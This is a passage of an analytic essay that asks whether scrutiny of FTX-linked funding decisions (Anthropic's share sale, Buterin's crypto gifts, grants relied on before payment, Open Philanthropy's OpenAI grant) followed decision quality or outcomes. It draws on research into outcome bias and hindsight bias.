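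The Wall Street Journal therefore did examine the charity, but the institute's summary covers only the tokens, not the Anthropic shares, which may be worth far more. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a listing price at which each $1 million invested in the Series B would have grown to about $74 million, allowing for the apparent share split. Neither Anthropic nor the charity has said how much the charity invested or whether it still holds the shares.

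Press coverage of Anthropic's listing mostly skipped its Series B round. KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a list that Reuters compiled in October 2026, names 15 investors and covers six funding rounds but leaves out the Series B. Omitting FTX is defensible because the estate had sold its stake, but omitting the round's other investors is less so because they may still own shares.

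Tallinn did get attention. *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, a Polish profile in Rzeczpospolita based on CNBC's reporting, says he could make tens of billions of dollars from Anthropic, whose technology he fears. That estimate may be too high, because the profile credits him with investing the whole $124 million of Anthropic's first round, which came from several people. The profile is about the irony of a pessimist getting rich. Tallinn declined to comment on his stake.

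Anthropic had few alternatives to investors like these. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that venture capital firms turned the company down for years because they disliked its unusual structure and its emphasis on safety over sales. This helps explain why so much of its early money came from one circle, but it also gave Anthropic more reason to ask how its members had made their fortunes. Nobody seems to have pressed the company on the smaller investors. Each put in much less than FTX, and none went bankrupt owing money to the public. The name change may also have hidden the connection, because Anthropic's announcement does not mention Polaris Ventures.

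### Vitalik Buterin's gifts of crypto

Charities can also receive new tokens from a donor who never paid for them. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, got half of all Shiba Inu coins from their anonymous founder, known as Ryoshi. Ryoshi joked that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't "rug us", meaning sell his share and crash the price.

In May 2021 Buterin gave a tenth of all the coins to a fund for Covid relief in India, along with other joke coins and about $1.8 million in Ether. Fortune (2021) reported that the price of Shiba Inu fell 33 per cent after the donation, cutting its market value by almost $4 billion. Two of the other donated coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44 and 57 per cent.

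Buterin also made a large crypto gift that year to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded and that later published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. As with the FTX grants, a group worried about AI took a great deal of money from one crypto billionaire. But the usual checks would have been easier, because Buterin was well known and anyone could follow his coins on a public blockchain. He also gave the coins outright, so the institute didn't depend on later instalments.

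After the price fell, a tenth of all Shiba Inu coins was worth about $760 million on paper, but a charity that tried to sell that many would have driven the price down further and received less. Alameda could not have sold all its FTT at the quoted price either. A charity that budgeted around the quoted value of such a gift could have ended up badly short of money even if the donor was honest. It could also have asked whether it was comfortable taking money, in effect, from the people who bought its memecoins. Those buyers knew they were gambling, unlike FTX customers, who thought their deposits were safe.

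Early news coverage focused on India and the crash in the coin's price. Buterin's support for AI groups drew more notice later, when Nirit Weiss-Blatt included him among the few donors behind campaigns for strict AI regulation. Critics asked mainly about his influence on policy, and seldom about what a charity should check before it accepts a newly invented currency. They had little reason to ask about that, because Buterin was in good standing and no creditors were demanding the money back.

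### Hiring on promised money

Many of FTX's grantees made plans before the money arrived. Their grants stopped when the company failed because FTX's charities had no endowment, a pool of invested money set aside for giving. A foundation with an endowment can keep paying grants after its donor's business fails.

Some recipients had committed to long projects by then. ProPublica's $5 million, due over three years, was for journalism on the origins of Covid-19, bioterrorism and preparing for future pandemics, according to Fortune (2022), which described recipients as "scrambling" to fill the gaps in their budgets. EV's projects had spent money they expected from grants that never arrived. In Berkeley, Lightcone finished buying the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel, on about 4 November 2022, two days after CoinDesk published Alameda's balance sheet. According to the FTX estate's court filing, the FTX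 Foundation had spent much of the year discussing the purchase with the Center for Applied Rationality, as a retreat centre for effective altruists. A $20 million loan from another company paid for the purchase and renovation, so the project continued without FTX.

Nonprofits routinely hire staff on the basis of pledges, and most could do very little if they waited for all the money to arrive. A multi-year grant from an established foundation is also a promise. FTX's promises were riskier for reasons that were obvious at the time. The Future Fund was less than a year old, and its money came from a few people at one company in a volatile industry. Even without fraud, a fall in crypto prices or a change of mind could have ended the grants.

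A recipient could have asked whether the later payments were already set aside. If they weren't, it could have hired people on shorter contracts or found a second funder. These precautions didn't require an investigation of FTX, though good staff may turn down a short contract. An endowment would have protected recipients much better against an honest business failure than against a fraud like FTX's. If FTX had paid for the endowment while it was insolvent, the estate could have tried to take that money back too.

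Reporters covered the resulting losses widely but mostly treated recipients as victims. That was fair for someone like Kettnaker, the Cambridge student who had to leave his course, but less obviously right for organisations with boards and finance staff. The Charity Commission's criticism of financial management at EV's UK charity was the closest thing to an official examination, and the other recipients faced no comparable inquiry. Hundreds of people had each made a small decision to rely on the money, and critics could hardly hold any one of them responsible for the total.

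### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, by contrast, was a single large decision by a known funder that published its reasons. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another board member.

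Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would pay for. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups working only on reducing risk, and that an early board seat would give Karnofsky a chance to influence its approach. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy accepted that the chance of success might be small, but thought the possible effect was large enough to justify the cost.

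It also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties were at least as close as the ones Kahn questioned at the Future Fund. The sums were also similar, as TIME counted about $33 million in Future Fund grants to organisations connected to MacAskill. Open Philanthropy said it had consulted other AI labs and safety groups before making the grant. Because Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties itself, readers could judge the conflict, which nobody outside the Future Fund could easily do in 2022. In August 2017, however, the foundation stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones, citing the privacy of staff and grantees.

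The grant had critics from the start. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman called it the largest Open Philanthropy had ever made. He argued that OpenAI's work on near-term systems would draw attention and money away from groups studying how to give a superintelligent machine the right values, and suspected long-term safety groups would find it harder to raise funds. Spending on AI safety has grown several times over since 2017, but nobody can know how much those groups would have received without the grant.

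As OpenAI became more powerful, effective altruists argued about whether the $30 million grant had sped up a dangerous race. Its defenders said that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have raised its next round sooner without the grant. Critics replied that the early money might have saved OpenAI from accepting a worse deal or paid for experiments that made later fundraising easier. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its running costs, so $10 million, a third of the grant, would have covered nearly a third of that year's budget. But OpenAI's founders had pledged up to $1 billion, and it could probably have found the money elsewhere.

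The grant doesn't strictly count as neglected, because people inside the movement have debated it for years. They mostly asked whether OpenAI was good for the world, and much less often whether Karnofsky should have taken part in a decision that involved his housemates. The donor's fortune was secure and the grantee flourished, so no bankruptcy or lawsuit brought the question to wider public attention.

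The benefits of the board seat are still hard to judge. One effective altruist recalled hearing from someone familiar with the grant that it had led to good changes at OpenAI, but that confidentiality agreements kept those changes secret. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review, at the end of the three years, of whether its involvement was making OpenAI a positive force for safety, but it does not appear to have published one.

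## Did the scrutiny follow the quality of the decisions or their outcomes?

Most of the decisions that critics overlooked turned out well, or at least didn't harm many people, while most of the decisions they criticized ended in losses. Critics may have been judging people by their luck, but a bad result can also be reasonable evidence of carelessness, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the critics were wrong. Psychologists have spent half a century studying how outcomes affect people's judgments of decisions.

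### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to think less of a decision because it turned out badly, even though a bad outcome doesn't make the reasoning behind it any worse. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

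Across all the matched cases, successes scored 0.70 higher than failures. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but they showed the bias too.

Another of their experiments resembles the argument over Anthropic's shares. Students read about a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice at 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when told it would have won. John Ray made a similar choice in 2024 when he sold the FTX estate's Anthropic shares, which later rose in value.

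In a third experiment, students favoured the worse decision-maker. Each student imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards, where drawing a red card would win the student and the classmate $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, but not after a red one. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing, although the classmate who lost had chosen better.

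*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they still showed the bias. Most people seem to think that results should count when judging a decision, so it is not surprising that many judged FTX's recipients by results.

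Because the study had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, it can't show whether people are too hard on failures or too generous to successes. In the FTX case, critics may likewise have been too harsh on the charities that lost money, too easy on Anthropic, or both.

### Hindsight bias

The students who judged the heart surgery knew the odds, but hindsight bias changes what people think the odds were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint of the classic 1975 experiments on this bias. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some estimated the chances of four possible endings. Others first read that one of the four had happened, which was often false, and then made the same estimates.

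Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. In all 24 comparisons, reading that something had happened made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. For example, students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses.

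Fischhoff then told new groups to ignore the ending. Students who tried to answer as if they didn't know it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Students who tried to guess what uninformed students had said raised theirs by 8.7 points. Anyone who asks today what a grant recipient should have foreseen in early 2022 is in much the same position as this second group. People also misremember their own forecasts. In a related study, students estimated the chances of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher chances than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

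Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject. Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of about 0.12 across all comparisons. The two failures may be the same experiment reported twice, since both looked at depressive symptoms and state the main result in almost the same words. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* adds a successful replication of a related 1977 experiment. Given how much other research supports it, hindsight bias is very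 probably real, but its size in any one setting is hard to predict.

The best protection against hindsight is to rely on records made before the outcome was known. In March 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1.3 per cent chance that FTX would default on customers within the year. In 2018, the executives who confronted Bankman-Fried wrote that he would lie for his own gain. So the theft looked unlikely beforehand, but doubts about his honesty already existed.

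### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey told their students everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome was no further evidence of how good the decision was. Outsiders seldom know that much. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is a useful clue when the decision-maker had information that the person judging the decision lacks, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. Effective Ventures has never published what checks it made on Bankman-Fried before accepting his money, so people are entitled to ask whether the loss suggests carelessness.

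An invented example shows how strong such a clue can be. Suppose 1,000 charities each accept a large gift, and 300 of them vet their donors carelessly. Of those 300, 5 per cent (15) miss a fraud. The careful charities miss some frauds too, and the table gives two possible rates.

| | Careful charities miss a fraud in 4% of cases | Careful charities miss a fraud in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Careless charities that missed a fraud | 15 | 15 |
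| Careful charities that missed a fraud | 28 | 7 |
| Chance that a charity that missed a fraud was careless | 35% | 68% |
| Chance that a charity with no such trouble was careless | 30% | 29% |

Before anything goes wrong, the chance that a given charity is careless is 30 per cent. If careful vetting barely helps, a missed fraud raises that chance only to 35 per cent, and most of the charities in trouble were careful but unlucky. If careful vetting catches most of the frauds that careless vetting misses, the chance rises to 68 per cent. A missed fraud multiplies the odds of carelessness by the careless charities' miss rate divided by the careful charities' miss rate. Starting from 30 per cent, a charity that missed a fraud is more likely to be careless than careful only if careless charities miss frauds more than about two and a third times as often as careful ones.

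The dispute over FTX is therefore about how much more a careful check would have found. It would probably have found very little about the theft of deposits, which even professional investors missed, but a few calls to former Alameda staff could have revealed much more about Bankman-Fried's honesty. The collapse is thus weak evidence against a student who failed to detect the theft and stronger evidence against an adviser who could easily have asked about Bankman-Fried's character. In MacAskill's case there is also direct testimony, which is better evidence than the collapse.

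FTX's recipients also differ from the charities in the example because they all had the same donor. One fraud gave them all a bad outcome, however carefully each had checked FTX. The collapse might be evidence about the recipients as a group, but it can't show which ones were careful. Judging that requires finding out what each recipient did.

An outcome can also teach people about the odds in similar cases. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck whose mix of colours is unknown, where each card improves the next guess. A charity offered money from a crypto fortune in 2023 had good reason to think fraud was more common than it had seemed a year earlier. That was a reason to make future checks stricter, but it did not prove that the old ones had been unreasonable.

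### The decisions side by side

| Decision | What was knowable at the time | How it turned out | How much scrutiny it drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Close personal ties, which the foundation disclosed | OpenAI became very powerful | Long debate within the movement, little of it about the ties |
| Lending to Alameda, 2018 | The firm was a few months old and had weak controls | The lenders got most of their money back | A few articles, none on what the lenders checked |
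| Open Philanthropy's partnership with Ben Delo, 2019 | His fortune came from a thinly regulated crypto exchange | Criminal charges, but no grantee lost money | Little in the press until FTX failed |
| Anthropic's sale of shares to FTX, 2021–22 | "Red flags", by Amodei's later account | Anthropic thrived | Some after the bankruptcy, very little by 2026 |
| Effective Ventures' acceptance of FTX gifts | Its own rules required an outside check | It repaid $26.8 million | A regulator and a law firm, with no published finding on the check |
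| MacAskill's endorsement of Bankman-Fried, 2022 | Former colleagues had complained since 2018 | A fraud conviction | Heavy and lasting |
| Small recipients' acceptance of grants, 2022 | A new crypto fortune, but not the theft | Many lost or repaid money | Mostly sympathetic |
| Spending of promised grants, 2022 | The fund was new and had no endowment | Gaps in budgets | Much on the losses, little on the planning |
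| The estate's sale of Anthropic shares, 2024 | A market price of about $30 a share | The shares rose about thirtyfold | Approval at first, heavy criticism in 2026 |

The estate's sale is the clearest case in which opinion followed the outcome. People mostly approved of the price in 2024. By late 2026 many thought the estate had sold far too early, although only the share price had changed. The case doesn't match the experiments exactly, because some customers had objected before the sale, and the loudest critics in 2026 may not have approved in 2024. Opinion of Anthropic's original decision to take the money moved in the opposite direction. That decision caused some worry when FTX failed and almost none once the shares were worth billions, even though nobody had learned that Anthropic's checks were any better than they had seemed.

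The partnership with Delo resembled the later dependence on Bankman-Fried, because in both cases effective altruists relied on a crypto founder whose industry had little regulation. The Centre for Effective Altruism tightened its donor checks after Delo's indictment, so the movement learned something from the case even though no grantee lost money. But Fortune questioned how leaders had courted Delo only in November 2022, two years after the charges, and did so because of FTX.

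Scrutiny of the people closest to Bankman-Fried matched what they knew much more closely. Reporters pressed MacAskill and Beckstead hard and treated students with small grants as victims, which was a roughly fair division of blame. Fame explains some of the pressure on MacAskill, a well-known author. An equally well-informed but obscure adviser would have faced less. Some criticism also came before there was an outcome to judge by. Cremer proposed her limits on donors' power in February 2022, before the collapse.

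Effective Ventures and Anthropic both took Bankman-Fried's money, but only Effective Ventures, a charity, had to explain itself to an official body. This is partly because the two organizations fared differently and partly because of the law. A regulator can demand a charity's records, and a bankruptcy estate can reclaim a gift much more easily than money paid for shares. Even if Anthropic had failed, it would probably have faced fewer official questions than Effective Ventures.

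People aren't necessarily reasoning badly when an outcome draws their attention to a decision. In a dispute with Hershey and Baron, Lipshitz (1995) similarly argued in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias. In the FTX case, outcomes largely determined which decisions people examined. People then usually held those who had been better informed to a higher standard.

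### The case for letting scandal lead

Scandals make evidence public. Before the collapse, few outsiders could have learned that Alameda had lost track of millions of dollars in coins in early 2018. Semafor later reported the losses, using Bankman-Fried's own documents, and the estate's court filings showed who had received money and how much. An investigator who had picked Alameda at random in 2021 would have had no power to demand this information.

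People also become more willing to talk after a failure. Naia Bouscal described the 2018 dispute under her own name in a magazine article published after FTX failed. Before then, former colleagues who criticised Bankman-Fried risked their standing in a movement that depended on his money.

Reporters and regulators can't examine everything, so it makes sense to start where people have been hurt. Baron and Hershey observe that successful policies seldom lead to official inquiries, and they don't treat this as a mistake. They also see some sense in punishing people more severely for worse damage, because it is usually hard to discover what someone knew, and serious damage suggests serious negligence.

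In the invented example, how well scandal identifies careless charities depends on how much careful vetting helps. If careful vetting catches most frauds, an investigator who looks only at charities in trouble examines 22 and finds 15 careless ones, while a random sample of 22 would contain about 7. If careful vetting barely helps, the investigator examines 43 charities and again finds 15 careless ones, only slightly more than the roughly 13 in a random sample of the same size.

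### The case against

In both versions of the example, 285 of the 300 careless charities never have a scandal, so nobody examines them and they have little reason to change. The loans to Alameda are probably a real case of this, since Tallinn and Ding never had to explain in public what they had checked. An observer learns almost nothing from the absence of a scandal, because the chance that a charity without one is careless is still 29 or 30 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all the charities.

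People who were careful but unlucky also get blamed in a scandal. Fischhoff calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for errors in a fallible system without admitting that it is fallible and trying to improve it. It is unfair to a researcher who made sensible enquiries in 2022 and later received a letter demanding the money back. Concluding that recipients should have spotted the fraud is self-defeating if it leads charities to put their effort into background searches that would miss the next one, when limiting how much they rely on a single donor would protect them better. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, makes the related point that people who find the past unsurprising may often be surprised by the future.

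A scandal can also make evidence harder to get. Lawyers kept MacAskill quiet for well over a year, and Effective Ventures never published a report from its own investigation. Some of the people who knew the most might have spoken more freely if the failure had involved no crime or lawsuits.

### How effective altruists revised their opinions

Effective altruists argued about hindsight almost from the start. One of them, Eric Neyman, asked what members of the movement should have done differently given the information they had at the time, and wanted each answer to explain plausibly how it would have led to a better result. That standard rules out "they should have known" but allows more modest answers, such as that someone should have called the people who left Alameda.

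Kulveit had defended ordinary recipients on similar grounds, and the earliest decisions are even easier to defend. MacAskill had no complaints about the student to consider when he told him about earning to give. Effective altruists joined Alameda in 2017, months before the dispute over its management. Anyone who blames them for the fraud needs to explain what they could have noticed at the time.

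A month after the bankruptcy, an anonymous donor to the movement's causes set out the opposite view in *I'm less approving of the EA community now*, a reply to a more favourable post by Will Aldred and Duncan Sabien. The donor's complaints included MacAskill's close ties to Bankman-Fried and effective altruists' general habit of treating FTX as something that had "happened" to them, although members of the movement had funded Alameda's start. The post also criticised recipients who said nothing when their Future Fund grants came from North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary. That last criticism is well founded, because recipients could see the unfamiliar name on the payment before FTX collapsed.

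The donor admitted that many of these facts had been available earlier, and that the collapse had drawn attention to them. Someone who learns new facts about how people behaved should change their opinion of those people, even if a disaster prompted the search, so this isn't outcome bias. The donor added that a reader who already knew the facts would have much less reason to think worse of the movement. The post also counted the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, against the movement, though one commenter thought better of the buyers because of it. The purchase had no bearing on whether anyone should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

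Another commenter blamed a belief among some effective altruists that very clever people could do without experience or formal rules. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, agreed that young members were too ready to reinvent business from first principles, and called the result a highly predictable catastrophe "for anyone who actually knew the inner workings of Alameda/FTX". With that qualification, he conceded most of what the recipients' defenders claim, since hardly any recipients knew those workings.

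MacAskill's first public statement divided the commenters too. On 11 November 2022 he wrote that he was not certain what had happened and would apologise if new information cleared FTX. One participant, who said he disagreed with MacAskill on almost everything else, gave him credit for admitting uncertainty while others were looking for people to blame. An anonymous critic replied that both the critic and the donor had been extremely confident of serious wrongdoing by that afternoon. They may well have been, since FTX had halted customer withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy. But the critic was recalling this weeks later, after much more had come out, and the students who made forecasts about Nixon's trips later remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

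The participant who had given MacAskill credit also thought social pressure had distorted opinion in both directions, because people were penalised for criticising Bankman-Fried before the collapse and for saying anything favourable about him or his associates afterwards. The critic disagreed, and said they would happily post under their own name that Bankman-Fried had done some good, but would not feel safe criticising the movement's norms that way.
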